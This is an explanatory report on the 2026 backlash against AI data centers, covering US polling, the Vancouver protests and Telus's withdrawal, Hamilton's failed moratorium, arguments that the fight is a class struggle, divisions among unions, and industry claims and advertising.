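By October, half of respondents in Politico's poll opposed a data center within three miles, up from 41% in July. Nearly half said Republicans were the party most eager to build them, up from 38% in January. In a CNBC poll that month, 80% of Democrats opposed a nearby AI data center and 4% supported one. Even Trump supporters who identify with the MAGA movement opposed one within 10 miles by 40% to 29%, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

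McKenzie Wilson, a strategist at the progressive firm Blue Rose Research, warned Democrats that Trump might suddenly change sides on data centers. If he did, the next polls would help show how much of the party gap comes from opinions of him rather than of data centers.

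## The Vancouver marches and what came of them

Opposition to data centers was growing in Canada too. In Vancouver, hundreds of people marched in May and June 2026 against two planned data centers. In November, Telus, the telecommunications company that was going to run them, pulled out. The protests were probably one reason, but Telus also had a new chief executive, mounting debt and a different plan for its AI business. The developer still intends to build the data centers.

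### The announcement and "sovereign AI"

On May 11, Telus's chief executive at the time, Darren Entwistle, and the federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced two data centers in Vancouver and the expansion of an existing one in Kamloops, a smaller city inland. Telus would develop the Vancouver pair with Westbank, a local real estate company. It had secured 85 MW of power for the three sites and expected to use more than 150 MW by 2032. Daily Hive's *Telus-Westbank AI data centre decision punted until after Vancouver election* (2026) and Vancity Lookout (2026) describe two quite different projects in Vancouver:

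| | Mount Pleasant | Downtown |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 111 East 5th Avenue | 150 West Georgia Street |
| Building | Six-story office building from 1977, to be converted | New building next to BC Place stadium |
| Power | Up to 26 MW | Up to 100 MW |
| Planned opening | Late 2026 | 2029 |
| City approval | Westbank applied for rezoning in September 2025 | Westbank had not applied by late July 2026 |

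Together these would use up to 126 MW. *Telus pulls out of two planned Vancouver AI data centres* (Galea and Castaldo, 2026), in the Globe and Mail, gives a total of 163 MW. That total is hard to reconcile with Telus's own figure for all three sites unless it refers to a later stage.

The projects were part of a federal program for "sovereign" AI data centers. The program aims to keep computing equipment and sensitive data in Canada and under Canadian control, partly for national security, according to Daily Hive's *Telus no longer a partner* (2026). The Government of Canada (2026) also said that researchers and businesses need computing power to compete in AI, and that building it in Canada would keep data, intellectual property and economic benefits in the country.

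A data center in Canada isn't necessarily sovereign. Meta, an American company, will control the C$13 billion campus it is building in Alberta. Telus's data centers would have been more Canadian, but the company planned to fill the two in Vancouver with about 63,000 chips from Nvidia, which is also American.

At first, the federal government offered public support and signed a non-binding memorandum with Telus, but committed no money. In its AI strategy, the government then promised C$500 million for Canadian AI companies and support for at least 850 MW of data centers by 2030 (Phan Nay, 2026, *Vancouver's Growing Anti-AI Movement*, The Tyee). The two Vancouver data centers would provide about 15% of that capacity. The latest federal budget set a target of 500 MW of new capacity, and the government could help by agreeing to buy computing power or by guaranteeing developers' debts.

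### No AI Vancouver

Torin LaRocque, an 18-year-old university student, had never been to a protest before founding No AI Vancouver. LaRocque and a friend put up posters and posted on Instagram, and on May 23, less than two weeks after the announcement, hundreds of people marched from Waterfront Station to city hall. The Tyee put the crowd at about 500, Vancity Lookout at more than 500, and Daily Hive's *Huge protest against Vancouver AI data centres sparks response from Telus* (2026) at an estimated 750. Moving crowds are hard to count, which could explain the difference.

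The second march, on June 27, went from the Vancouver Art Gallery over the Cambie Bridge to city hall. Phan Nay reported that nearly 1,000 people came. Going by The Tyee's figures for the two marches, attendance almost doubled in five weeks, but it grew by only about a third if Daily Hive's figure for May is right. The June march was large for a protest on this issue. The five American protests of July 18 with reported attendance drew about 120 people in total.

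Guerric Haché, an organizer with the group, said people in 13 other cities, from British Columbia to New Brunswick, protested on the same day. Some were facing much bigger projects than the 26 MW one in Vancouver's Mount Pleasant, which would be too small to count as hyperscale. In Olds, Alberta, the developer Synapse wants to build ten data centers and a 1.4-gigawatt gas plant about 130 meters from one resident's front door. Near Regina, Saskatchewan, Bell has proposed a 300 MW data center. Canada has five hyperscale data centers in operation and at least 96 in development, according to a toolkit from the Council of Canadians, an advocacy group.

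No AI Vancouver called a third rally for July 26. Some politicians supported the movement. Emily Lowan, leader of the BC Green Party, spoke at the first march, as did Solomon Yi-Kieran, a city council candidate for the left-wing Coalition of Progressive Electors (COPE). Both parties wanted a moratorium. A petition promoted by No AI Vancouver had nearly 14,000 signatures by June 22, according to Daily Hive's *Protest march to stop Vancouver AI data centres to impact weekend traffic* (2026). A separate COPE petition had more than 8,000 by July 10.

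### What the marchers wanted and what Telus answered

Water was one of the most common complaints. Vancouver had Stage 2 water restrictions at the time of the first march and stricter Stage 3 restrictions by the second. Telus replied that closed-loop cooling would use 90% less water than a traditional data center and save about 300 million liters a year. If both figures are right, the Vancouver data centers would still use about 33 million liters (almost 9 million gallons) a year.

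That is about 90,000 liters a day, roughly what 300 people would use at 300 liters each, and very little for a city of more than 600,000. The comparison with a traditional data center doesn't look exaggerated either. Telus's figures imply that a traditional center would use about 333 million liters a year, whereas removing 126 MW of heat entirely by evaporation would take around 1.7 billion.

LaRocque told Daily Hive that the data centers would use more than 1,400 liters of water a day if each of 60,000 chips answered one prompt daily. But a chip can answer far more prompts than that, and Telus's figures imply about 65 times as much water.

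Yi-Kieran had a better argument. Even if Telus was telling the truth, they said, it wasn't fair for a new data center to take 33 million liters while the city was in a drought. This objection is more about fairness than supply, so showing that the amount is small doesn't fully answer it. Telus's plan to use recycled water from the stadium might answer it, if that water covered most of the data centers' summer needs.

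Electricity is a bigger concern. The Council of Canadians estimates that 126 MW is enough for about 94,500 homes. Telus said its power would be 98% renewable and its data centers 80% more energy-efficient than traditional ones. Efficiency reduces the power needed for a given amount of computing, but the 126 MW would still be new demand, and clean power used to meet it couldn't replace fossil fuels elsewhere. Chuck Wright, who lives two blocks from the Mount Pleasant site, pointed out that British Columbia was already considering more dams as demand soared.

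BC Hydro, the provincial utility, told The Tyee that the data centers would not affect nearby residents' electricity rates, but any added costs could fall on all of its customers. It also said it was connecting large users in phases to protect affordability. Councillor Sean Orr of COPE raised the question of who would pay for grid upgrades, and neither statement answers it.

Telus also promised to send waste heat to two district energy systems, which pipe heat from a central source to many buildings. It said this would heat the equivalent of 150,000 homes. If the data centers ran at 126 MW all year, they would produce about 7,400 kilowatt-hours of heat per home. That might be enough to heat a modest apartment, but only if the systems could use almost all of the heat, including in summer, so the true number of homes is probably much lower.

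Heating buildings with waste heat is a sound idea, because it would replace some of the natural gas that Creative Energy, which runs the downtown system, burns to heat more than 200 buildings. Creative Energy isn't a neutral judge, since Westbank owns part of it, but its president, Kieran McConnell, acknowledged that conventional equipment might have to release excess heat in "extreme scenarios." Cheryl Cameron, another Mount Pleasant resident, was worried about this because many of her neighbors have no air conditioning and rely on open windows.

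None of these answers, including better cooling, addresses objections to AI itself. Vancouver has a large creative industry, and No AI Vancouver said companies had built the technology by stealing copyrighted work from artists, writers and filmmakers. Eddy Pedreira, president of the Canadian Animation Guild, had fought for protections against AI at work and spoke at a meeting about the data centers. One marcher told The Tyee, "I hate AI." But stopping the two data centers in Vancouver would not protect an animator's job, because studios could use AI that runs on computers elsewhere.

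In a Simon Fraser University survey of 1,000 British Columbians, 65% said the potential risks of AI outweighed the benefits, up from 56% in 2024 (Phan Nay, 2026, *‘We Want a Role’*). Vancouver's marchers therefore had many potential supporters, although the survey asked about AI in general, not data centers.

The strongest complaint is about consultation. The city had called the Mount Pleasant project "Bulk Data Storage" in its public materials, and many residents didn't realize it was an AI data center until Telus and Solomon announced it. By then a two-week comment period had ended. The city answered that the term was the established zoning category, that the rezoning process doesn't distinguish between kinds of data, and that it normally examines power, cooling, noise and water when a developer applies for a development permit.

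This defense may be accurate, but it also explains the residents' frustration, because council would decide whether to allow a data center before the city had examined most of the effects they cared about. Anne Pasek, who studies data centers and climate politics at Trent University, described a "country-wide democratic gap" and said communities lack the information and time to weigh such projects.

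### City council in July

The center-right party ABC Vancouver, led by Mayor Ken Sim, controlled the council that summer. On July 15 Councillor Lucy Maloney of OneCity, a progressive party, put forward a motion that she had described a week earlier as a temporary pause on large AI data centers. The final text was milder. Maloney (2026), in *Addressing the Risks of Digital Infrastructure*, asked city staff to work out:

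- how to make developers pay for an independent study of water, emissions, noise, heat and jobs before rezoning or permitting
- whether a special business license could force data centers to publish their water use, power use and noise levels every year
- how the city could get more public benefits from them, such as larger payments from developers

Staff would have had to report on these points before council considered the Mount Pleasant rezoning, so the motion would have paused that project but not banned it. All 21 speakers supported the motion. Seven council members, including Sim, voted against it, according to the City of Vancouver's *Report to Council* (2026). Councillor Pete Fry, a Green, was absent, so the three supporters were apparently Maloney, Orr and Rebecca Bligh.

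The same day, council approved a motion to look into creating a technology hub, with only Maloney and Orr opposed. Maloney told Dellplain (*Vancouver's AI Data Centre Divide Deepens*, 2026) that asking for rules was not "anti-business or anti-tech".

Six days later, the same council unanimously canceled a July 23 public hearing on the Mount Pleasant rezoning. It sent the project back to staff for more consultation, which delayed a decision until after the October election. The project fit the city's existing land-use plan, so the city didn't have to hold a hearing, but staff had recommended one because of the unusual public interest. They had received 579 submissions, some of them supportive.

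ABC's Brian Montague, who proposed the delay, said it would give council time for other business. Yi-Kieran called it a win for public pressure. Both explanations could be true, since a hearing with hundreds of interested people would have taken a lot of time in the last meetings before the summer break.

### The election and Telus's withdrawal

In August, *AI data centers are coming to Vancouver* (Fishman, 2026), an article in a student newspaper, described the resistance as successful. That was premature, because neither project had been canceled. COPE was still campaigning for a moratorium in September (Jäger, 2026, *COPE calls for moratorium on AI data centres*).

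On October 17, Sim lost to Fry, who became the city's first Green mayor. *Vancouver progressives take power as Green Pete Fry is elected mayor* (The Canadian Press, 2026) called the turnout massive. COPE and the Greens won four council seats each, OneCity won one and ABC kept one, according to *COPE, Green, and OneCity candidates form left-wing and progressive supermajority* (Chan, 2026). Yi-Kieran was among the new councillors. Of the seven people who had voted against Maloney's motion, only Mike Klassen of ABC remained on the council.

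Four weeks later, on November 14, Daily Hive reported that Telus had left both Vancouver projects. The company confirmed this but gave no reason. An unnamed source told Galea and Castaldo that a lack of local support had made Telus reconsider and that the level of opposition would have made it hard to go ahead. The source also said the company was still open to opportunities at the two sites.

Galea and Castaldo also describe a change of strategy after Entwistle retired at the end of June. The new chief executive, Victor Dodig, began selling assets and cut the dividend. Entwistle's plan had included buying expensive AI chips that could soon become outdated. Dodig still wanted Telus in the data center business, but with more emphasis on connecting other companies' data centers to its fiber network. He was also considering data center "shells", buildings with a secure power supply but no computers.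 Telus was under financial pressure too. Its share price had fallen nearly 25% since the start of the year, according to Riehl (2026) in *Telus pulls out of two government-backed AI data centres in Vancouver*.

Westbank said it would continue with both projects and had already chosen new Canadian partners who would meet the government's sovereignty requirements. It planned to announce them in the coming months. Until it names them, it is hard to know how firm the plan is. Daily Hive has reported that a court appointed a receiver for another Westbank site downtown, so the developer may have financial problems of its own.

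On November 18, the new council unanimously passed a stronger version of Maloney's July motion. It told staff to "urgently develop" a requirement for independent studies, while the July version only asked how they might develop one, according to Jäger (2026) in *Vancouver city council votes unanimously to 'address the risks'*. Yi-Kieran added an amendment asking for a definition that separates AI data centers from ordinary data storage. This should make it harder for a future project to go unnoticed under the name "Bulk Data Storage".

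The vote did not impose a moratorium, even though COPE had campaigned for one and held four seats. The new requirement will apply only once staff have written it. Dellplain (2026) reported in *Council attempts to tackle the many unknowns* that in late November the city was still preparing another round of public consultation on the Mount Pleasant project.

### How much the marches caused

The marches probably had their clearest effect on the July delay. They helped turn an obscure rezoning into a well-known dispute. People sent in hundreds of comments, and staff cited those comments as their reason for recommending a hearing. Some people would have written in without a march, and Montague gave a different reason for the delay. But council seems unlikely to have sent the project back for more consultation if nobody had complained about the first round.

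The council had just refused to order further study and might well have approved the rezoning in July. The delay left the decision to a later council with only one ABC member.

The evidence that data centers decided the election is much weaker. Yi-Kieran had predicted that people would think about them when they voted, and the parties most critical of the projects did well. But ABC also lost all its seats on the park board and school board, which don't decide on rezonings. That looks more like a general rejection of the party. COPE, which campaigned hardest on data centers, won no more council seats than the Greens, and its candidate for mayor lost to Fry.

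The November vote for independent studies was mostly a result of the election. Maloney lost in July despite a room full of supporters. Four months later nearly the same idea passed unanimously, and the main difference was who sat on the council.

Telus's decision to withdraw is the hardest to explain. The company stayed through both marches and withdrew only after the election, which suggests that the marches alone didn't cause it to leave. It may have worried more that the council would refuse the rezoning or add expensive conditions. If so, the marches mattered mainly because they had helped delay the rezoning decision. But a new chief executive who didn't want to buy so many chips could have dropped the projects even if Mount Pleasant residents had welcomed them.

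Telus's other plans fit both explanations. It is still expanding in Kamloops, to 20 MW by the end of 2028, and looking for sites elsewhere in the province, which it could be doing either to avoid opposition in Vancouver or to find cheaper projects. The unnamed source's statement is direct evidence that local opposition was a cause, but it is only one person's account, and a company may be more comfortable blaming opponents than admitting that it can no longer afford a project.

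Local opposition probably helped cause Telus's withdrawal, but it may not have been enough without the change of strategy. If Westbank's new partners go ahead, the data centers will still be built, and the marches will have changed only who runs them and what the city knows about them.

### Hamilton's rejected pause

In June, hundreds of people gathered outside city hall in Hamilton, an industrial city in Ontario, to oppose a proposed data center. Later that month, the city moved to pause new data centers for one year. The pause still needed a bylaw to take effect, although The Tyee described it as a policy that had already passed. In July, council rejected the bylaw 10–6, according to Water Canada's *Hamilton Council rejects landmark data centre pause*.

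Mayor Andrea Horwath and other opponents of the bylaw argued that a pause could scare off more than C$2 billion in provincial and federal technology investment. Council had also received legal advice in private. Members worried that a general pause might not survive a court challenge or cover exempt academic projects, such as one led by McMaster University.

The June decision was probably easier because it didn't yet stop anything. Once the pause was about to become law, councillors had to consider lost investment and lawsuits. Vancouver's council never faced that choice. In July it only had to put off one application, and in November it asked for studies, which are easier to defend in court than a ban. That may be why both votes were unanimous.

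Hamilton has the same zoning problem as Vancouver. Councillor Nrinder Nann, who led the campaign for the pause, said the closest category in the city's rules was a "data processing establishment", a 15-year-old definition written for places that store information. Nann also questioned closed-loop cooling because the liquid contains chemicals that operators must top up or eventually dispose of. City staff are still studying what rules Hamilton can set and expect to have a plan in early 2027. Nann said an application could come forward at any time before then.

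## The argument that the fight is a class struggle

Some writers on the left describe the data center fight as a struggle between the people who own AI companies and the people who work for a living. The sociologist William I. Robinson (2026) gave the fullest version of this argument in June 2026, in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is the Newest Frontier*, published by the left-wing outlet Truthout. He calls AI in the hands of global capital "an instrument of class warfare". Earlier that month, the technology journalist Brian Merchant (2026) argued in *Working class neighborhoods are resisting data centers* that the opposition is grounded in working-class politics. His case is narrower and mainly about American neighborhoods.

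Only a few writers call the fight a class struggle, nearly all of them in left-wing outlets. But a milder version of the complaint is common. In Milltown's poll, 59% of voters objected that AI's gains would go mainly to corporations.

### How the argument works

Robinson first argues that the companies that own and control AI gain power over businesses, governments, schools and hospitals as these institutions increasingly depend on it. Robinson sees a new ruling bloc forming from Silicon Valley, Wall Street and the Pentagon.

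On this view, workers lose jobs to AI because employers automate some work and simplify the rest, which leaves the remaining jobs less skilled and less secure. Communities that host data centers also face higher bills, pollution and the loss of water.

A data center also gives people something they can refuse. *The fight against AI datacenters isn't just about tech* (Taylor and Levin, 2026), a Guardian essay from May, describes data centers as a "choke point that people can reach out and touch". It is easier for residents to fill a zoning meeting than for a worker to confront an algorithm. Robinson adds that similar protests are happening in many countries and concludes that together they amount to "working class struggle from below".

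The choke point may be weaker than Taylor and Levin suggest. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, voted against a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued the town of 3,000 and got a settlement that let them build. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders give this example in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier on Security, 2026) and also warn that smaller, cheaper AI models could reduce the demand for large data centers. Companies can also build somewhere else, possibly in a poorer place with less power to refuse.

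A bigger problem is what "working class" means. Robinson calls the protests a class struggle because of whom they oppose, not who takes part. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), by Aaron Regunberg of the advocacy group Public Citizen, counts suburban homeowners in Missouri and conservative farmers in Michigan as part of a working-class coalition. Timothy Grosser, who turned down $10 million for his 250-acre farm in Kentucky, is a doctor. If the working class includes everyone who isn't a technology billionaire, the claim that the fight is a class struggle is true almost by definition and doesn't explain much.

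### What host communities gain

In May, the journalist David Sirota made a simpler economic argument in Jacobin's *Nobody Wants Data Centers in Their Backyard*. Sirota writes that people living near data centers seem to get little benefit from them. They may face noise and higher electricity and water rates, while tax breaks for the companies could raise taxes on everyone else. By this argument, opposition is predictable, and explaining it doesn't require a theory of global capitalism.

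The class argument is probably strongest on jobs, because data centers need few permanent workers for their cost. Meta's $50 billion data center in rural Louisiana is supposed to bring 1,000 permanent jobs, or one for every $50 million spent. But community leaders there say that sales tax revenue has risen by 2,000%, which has paid for $50,000 bonuses for teachers (Gault, 2026, *Black Neighborhoods Are Twice as Likely To House a Data Center*). A host community can therefore gain a lot, at least during construction.

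### The examples from other countries

Robinson's best example is Ireland, where data centers use more than 20% of the electricity. Robinson writes that Dublin's data centers alone use more than all the country's urban homes. According to official Irish statistics for 2023, data centers used 21% and urban homes 18%, but the 21% covers data centers nationwide. Robinson also cites a Friends of the Earth projection that data centers could add nearly $740 to a household's bills over the next decade, or about $6 a month. Rich and poor households would both pay this, but it would take a larger share of a poor household's income.

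In 2024, an environmental court in Chile partly reversed the permit for a Google data center in Santiago, and the company said it would start again with a design that used less water. Robinson says activists shut down Google's expansion plans, which is a little too strong. The activists won a real concession, but Google didn't give up on building.

Residents of the Malaysian state of Johor held what Robinson calls the country's first data center protest. They demanded compensation for dust and noise. People living beside any large construction site might make the same demand, and it doesn't challenge who owns AI.

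These cases are good evidence that data centers cause similar complaints in very different countries, but weaker evidence of a shared class struggle. Rogers, Levin and Eubanks (2026), in *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*, instead see the protests as a new direction for climate action.

### Whether poorer people object more

In Gallup's March poll, Jones found no meaningful differences in total opposition by income, education or race. This counts against both the view that the opposition comes mainly from workers and the critics' view that it comes from the comfortable middle class.

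The sociologist Holly Buck, one of those critics, compares moratoriums to "not in my backyard" politics in Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) and argues that they would probably concentrate wealth further. According to Taylor and Levin, Buck is concerned that moratoriums would deny poor people the benefits of AI tools.

However, a poll of opinions doesn't show whether the people who organize are mostly poor or mostly rich. To investigate this, the data scientist Geoff Holtzman matched 1,479 operating, proposed and canceled data centers to census data on their neighborhoods. In the poorest quarter of those neighborhoods, 19.0% of data centers met resistance, compared with 3.8% in the wealthiest quarter. In *Data Center Blocking Ain’t Class Warfare* (2026), Holtzman calls the study "non-rigorous" but sides with Regunberg.

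The fivefold gap is probably too large. Holtzman also reports that 16.5% of live proposals and 58.5% of canceled or suspended ones faced resistance, and that the canceled or suspended proposals made up 27% of all contested projects. The resistance rate for both groups combined was therefore about 20%. Since even the poorest neighborhoods had a rate of only 19%, the income comparison must also include data centers that are already operating.

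Operating data centers tend to be in richer neighborhoods, and many opened before protests were common, so wealthy areas may have had fewer protests partly because their data centers are older. A fairer test would compare only projects proposed in the same year. The "poorest" group also includes neighborhoods with median incomes of up to $72,000, not far below the national median of about $81,000 that Holtzman's figures imply.

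Holtzman's data are more convincing on where companies now want to build:

| Neighborhoods with | Median household income | Share of people with college degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Operating data centers | $105,000 | 1.5 times the national average |
| Proposed data centers | $89,000 | 10–20% below the national average |

Poorer places could end up with more data centers even if everyone disliked them equally, because a developer could win over a poor town for much less money. In the University of Virginia's poll, the median tax rebate people wanted in return for supporting a local data center was $10,000 for those with household incomes under $75,000, $25,000 for those between $75,000 and $150,000, and $50,000 for those above that, according to the National Security Institute. The amounts rise roughly in line with income, so richer people don't necessarily object more strongly.

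The burden of existing data centers seems more clearly linked to race than to income. A study of 5,291 data centers found that the odds of hosting one were 2.2 times as high for majority-Black neighborhoods as for white neighborhoods in the same state, after accounting for income, education and land costs. The odds were 2.6 times as high for majority-Hispanic neighborhoods and 4.2 times as high for majority-Asian ones. But Gault reports that most hyperscale data centers, the kind that many of the recent fights are about, are in white rural communities.

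EDGI's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* found that people living within a mile of the data centers it studied were disproportionately people of color and breathed more polluted air than the national median, but usually weren't disproportionately poor.

### Unions on both sides

Organized workers disagree about data centers, which is a serious problem for the idea that labor is fighting capital. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) sets out where the main unions stood in June:

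| Union | Position |
|---|---|
| North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), over 3 million members | Wants the construction work and has partnerships with AI companies |
| International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), about 900,000 | Opposes any ban; wants strong labor standards |
| National Nurses United | Endorses the Sanders moratorium |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Wants a slowdown but hasn't endorsed the moratorium |
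| American Federation of Teachers, nearly 2 million | Doesn't support a moratorium; wants safeguards |
| American Association of University Professors | Endorses a moratorium |

The AFL-CIO, the federation that most of these unions belong to, adopted a compromise resolution at its June convention. The federation demanded that data centers be built with union labor, that workers be protected against AI, and that technology companies pay for their share of energy and water. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, said the resolution fell short on unions' concerns about AI.

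The building trades have good reasons for their position. A survey cited in Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) found that about a third of data center construction is union work, three times the rate for construction as a whole. About 700 union tradespeople are now working on the data center in Saline Township that local officials voted to reject.

Unions also defend projects in public more bluntly than the companies do. Fortune (2026) quotes Rob Bair, president of Pennsylvania's building trades council, telling critics that data centers "create a hell of a lot of construction jobs". Bair thinks communities should ask technology companies for what they need instead of just refusing projects.

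Supporters of the class argument answer that these jobs are temporary. *The nationwide fight against AI data centers is a struggle*, from the socialist outlet Liberation News, accuses companies of setting blue-collar workers' livelihoods against white-collar workers' futures. That may be right in the long run, but an electrician needs work this year, and turning down a job in Michigan wouldn't save an office job elsewhere. In Jacobin's article on the unions, Ginny Hogan suggests the trades could use their position to demand job protection and a share of the profits. This seems more realistic than asking them to give up the work.

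In November, the labor organizer Stephen Lerner was still urging unions to take part, in Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026).

### Whether conservatives speak of class

Conservative leaders such as Amy Kremer and Steve Bannon share some of the anger at AI billionaires but draw different conclusions. Kremer's group, Humans First, talks mainly about consent and local control. It wants towns to have a say over what companies build, not workers to own the companies.

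Class-based organizing can still reach conservative areas. Convergence describes KPU, a group that brings together poor and working people in Appalachia, a region many Democrats have written off, and is now fighting a data center there. Residents can join such a campaign without accepting its theory. Even *Labor Must Lead Fight Against AI Bosses* (2026), from the Marxist newspaper Workers Vanguard, attributes much of the opposition to secrecy, fear for jobs and a feeling of having no control.

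### Public ownership and a share of the profits

If the main problem is who owns AI, regulating data center buildings won't solve it. Jacobin's *Socialists Can Lead in the Fight Against AI Data Centers* (2026) presents one proposal, public power (publicly owned electric utilities), as a cause that crosses party lines. Public power can give voters more control. In Imperial County, for example, voters rejected a data center-backed candidate for their utility's board. But public ownership doesn't decide who pays, and BC Hydro's customers could still share the costs of Vancouver's data centers.

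Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. On June 18 he introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on their stock, payable in shares. The shares would go into a public fund worth an estimated $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the shares' voting rights to block decisions that hurt the public.

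Sanders's office says a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. But the largest AI companies have paid small dividends or none, so either they would have to pay out much more or the fund would have to sell shares and give up some control. If share prices halved, a 5% payment would fall to about $500 per person.

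President Trump has supported the general idea but not this version. On June 5 he said a government stake could be "a partnership with the American public" and promised to "look into" it, according to Columbia Gorge News. The White House hadn't said how large the stake should be. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put shares into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. It also reports that the administration's talks centered on companies giving up shares voluntarily. Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when it was introduced.

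Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had privately promoted a government stake well before Sanders announced the bill, and OpenAI formally proposed a public wealth fund in April, according to Fortune (2026). Altman rejected the 50% share, which would take control away from the companies. But he supports the idea of a government stake, so such a stake isn't obviously a victory for workers. Robinson warns that public stakes can also subsidize companies, and says the result depends on the terms and on how much pressure people apply.

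A fund would also give the public a financial reason to want more data centers, because the payments would grow with the companies. It would do little for the people who live beside a data center, who would get the same $1,000 as everyone else.

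## The case for building and the attempts to win the public over

Supporters of data centers say the public has good reasons to want more of them, even without owning part of the companies. They point to economic growth, local tax revenue, competition with China and what AI could do with more computing power. Companies have spent millions of dollars making this case, and several message tests suggest that voters are open to persuasion, but opposition has kept rising.

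### Growth, jobs and taxes

The largest economic figures come from the Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A study the group commissioned from the consulting firm PwC, cited in its *Reports and Publications*, credits the industry with $926.9 billion of US GDP in 2024, 5.5 million jobs and $204.4 billion in taxes.

About 1 million of those jobs are in the industry itself, and the other 4.5 million are at suppliers and at businesses where workers spend their wages. The totals don't subtract what the same people and money would have produced elsewhere, so they describe the industry's size better than what the country would lose without it. They also depend on definitions. PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2025) counted 603,900 direct jobs for 2023, but the 2026 edition puts that year's figure at around 1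 million, according to a summary in PPC Land.

The growth argument starts with how much companies are investing. Gioino (2026), in *Trump calls data center opponents ‘backwards and poor’*, reports that investment in AI computing reached roughly 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, twice the share of a year earlier. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). This doesn't mean the economy would have stood still without data centers, because, as Furman noted at the time, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, which would have helped other industries grow.

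A newer estimate is much smaller. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to compare the economy with and without the construction boom. It estimated that data centers had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because companies import most of the equipment. Together with the stock market boom that came with them, they had raised GDP by 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If share prices fell, much of that gain could disappear.

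Furman's estimate leaves out any productivity gains from AI, which are the main economic reason to build. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), Federal Reserve economists write that AI seems to have the features of a general-purpose technology like electricity, which spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to other inventions. Such a technology can raise productivity for many years, and a long halt to construction would eventually limit how many people could use AI. So far, though, the economists find only small effects on productivity, and Furman calls the signs of a gain "debatable and not large".

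Nicholas Muller, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that the environmental damage from data centers equals about 5% of the industry's contribution to GDP, though in some states the damage exceeds that contribution. Muller's preliminary comparison suggests that the damage from AI's energy use is small relative to the potential productivity gains. But the damage is already happening, and the people living with it may not share in those gains.

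Local tax revenue is a more certain benefit. In Quincy, Washington, data centers make up more than half of the property-tax base, according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026). The investor Gavin Baker used Quincy as an example in a six-part defense of data centers that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped spread. Construction also brings business to a town. In Richland Parish, Louisiana, where Meta is building a data center, Fortune (2026) reported that Tim and Lindsey Allen were preparing more than 1,600 tacos for construction workers.

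Orders like that mostly end when construction does. Gioino reports that a $10 billion campus in Lebanon, Indiana, employs more than 4,000 workers at peak construction but will keep only around 300. Property taxes last longer, so they are a better argument than jobs. At least 10 states each lose more than $100 million a year to data center tax breaks. Those losses fall largely on state budgets, while property taxes mostly go to local governments, so a county can be right to want a data center even if the state loses money on it.

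### China and the places that would say yes

In July 2026, a Chinese model topped a ranking of AI coding ability. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, complained that American politicians were banning new data centers. "This is how you lose the AI race," he said (quoted in Klippenstein, 2026, *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*).

The argument has some force because the whole country would benefit from staying ahead of China, while the noise and water use stay local. Towns deciding for themselves could turn down projects that would be good for the country overall. However, Trump said in August that the United States was leading China "by a lot", according to Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026). If the lead is large, the country could probably let some towns refuse without falling behind, although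 keeping the lead may require building a lot elsewhere.

Supporters also warn that a town's refusal only sends the project somewhere else. Trump wrote that "plenty of other places" want data centers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers will be ‘backwards’* (2026). An analysis by the company Learnewable, described in Inside Climate News' *The Data Center Industry’s PR Blitz Is Backfiring*, offers evidence for this: it found that developers are moving toward counties with fewer people and fewer restrictions. In North Carolina, the real estate company Natelli withdrew a project near Apex because of local opposition. It may now build one in rural Vance County, near five neighborhoods, a school and a church.

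These moves are within the United States, which weakens the argument about China. If a developer can easily find another American site, one town's refusal does the country little harm. The warning about China applies better to a national moratorium, which would leave developers no other site in the country. If projects do move to places with weaker rules, that supports common standards as much as it supports accepting the first proposal.

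### Advertising and Trump's criticism

Meta spent about $6.4 million on television ads in late 2025, in Washington and eight state capitals, according to Techstrong.it's *Meta Spends Millions to Rebrand Data Centers Amid Growing Political Backlash*. The choice of cities suggests Meta wanted to reach legislators as well as voters. In one ad, Meta promised jobs and showed a diner, a farm and a high school football field in Altoona, Iowa. In the New York Times' *Meta Campaigns to Change Opinions on Data Centers* (2026), the California legislator Diane Papan worried that towns would commit to the industry and ask in 10 years, "What have we done to ourselves?" The campaign was small by Meta's standards, since the company's planned capital spending for 2026 works out to $6.4 million about every 24 minutes.

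The Data Center Coalition has set up advocacy groups in eight states under names such as Virginia Connects. In *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, Moore (2026) counted nearly 54 million YouTube views of the groups' ads in five of those states, though one person can account for many views. The North Carolina group's ads don't mention the coalition. Mitzi Parrott, whose land could border a data center in Vance County, saw one of the ads during the evening news and guessed that the industry was behind it.

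The ad said that data centers pay for "every single kilowatt hour". Inside Climate News points out that most businesses and households do too, and until July most data centers in North Carolina paid no sales tax on their electricity. The claim also leaves out the cost of new power plants. Mike Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Moore that data centers were not covering that cost in most cases that had reached regulators.

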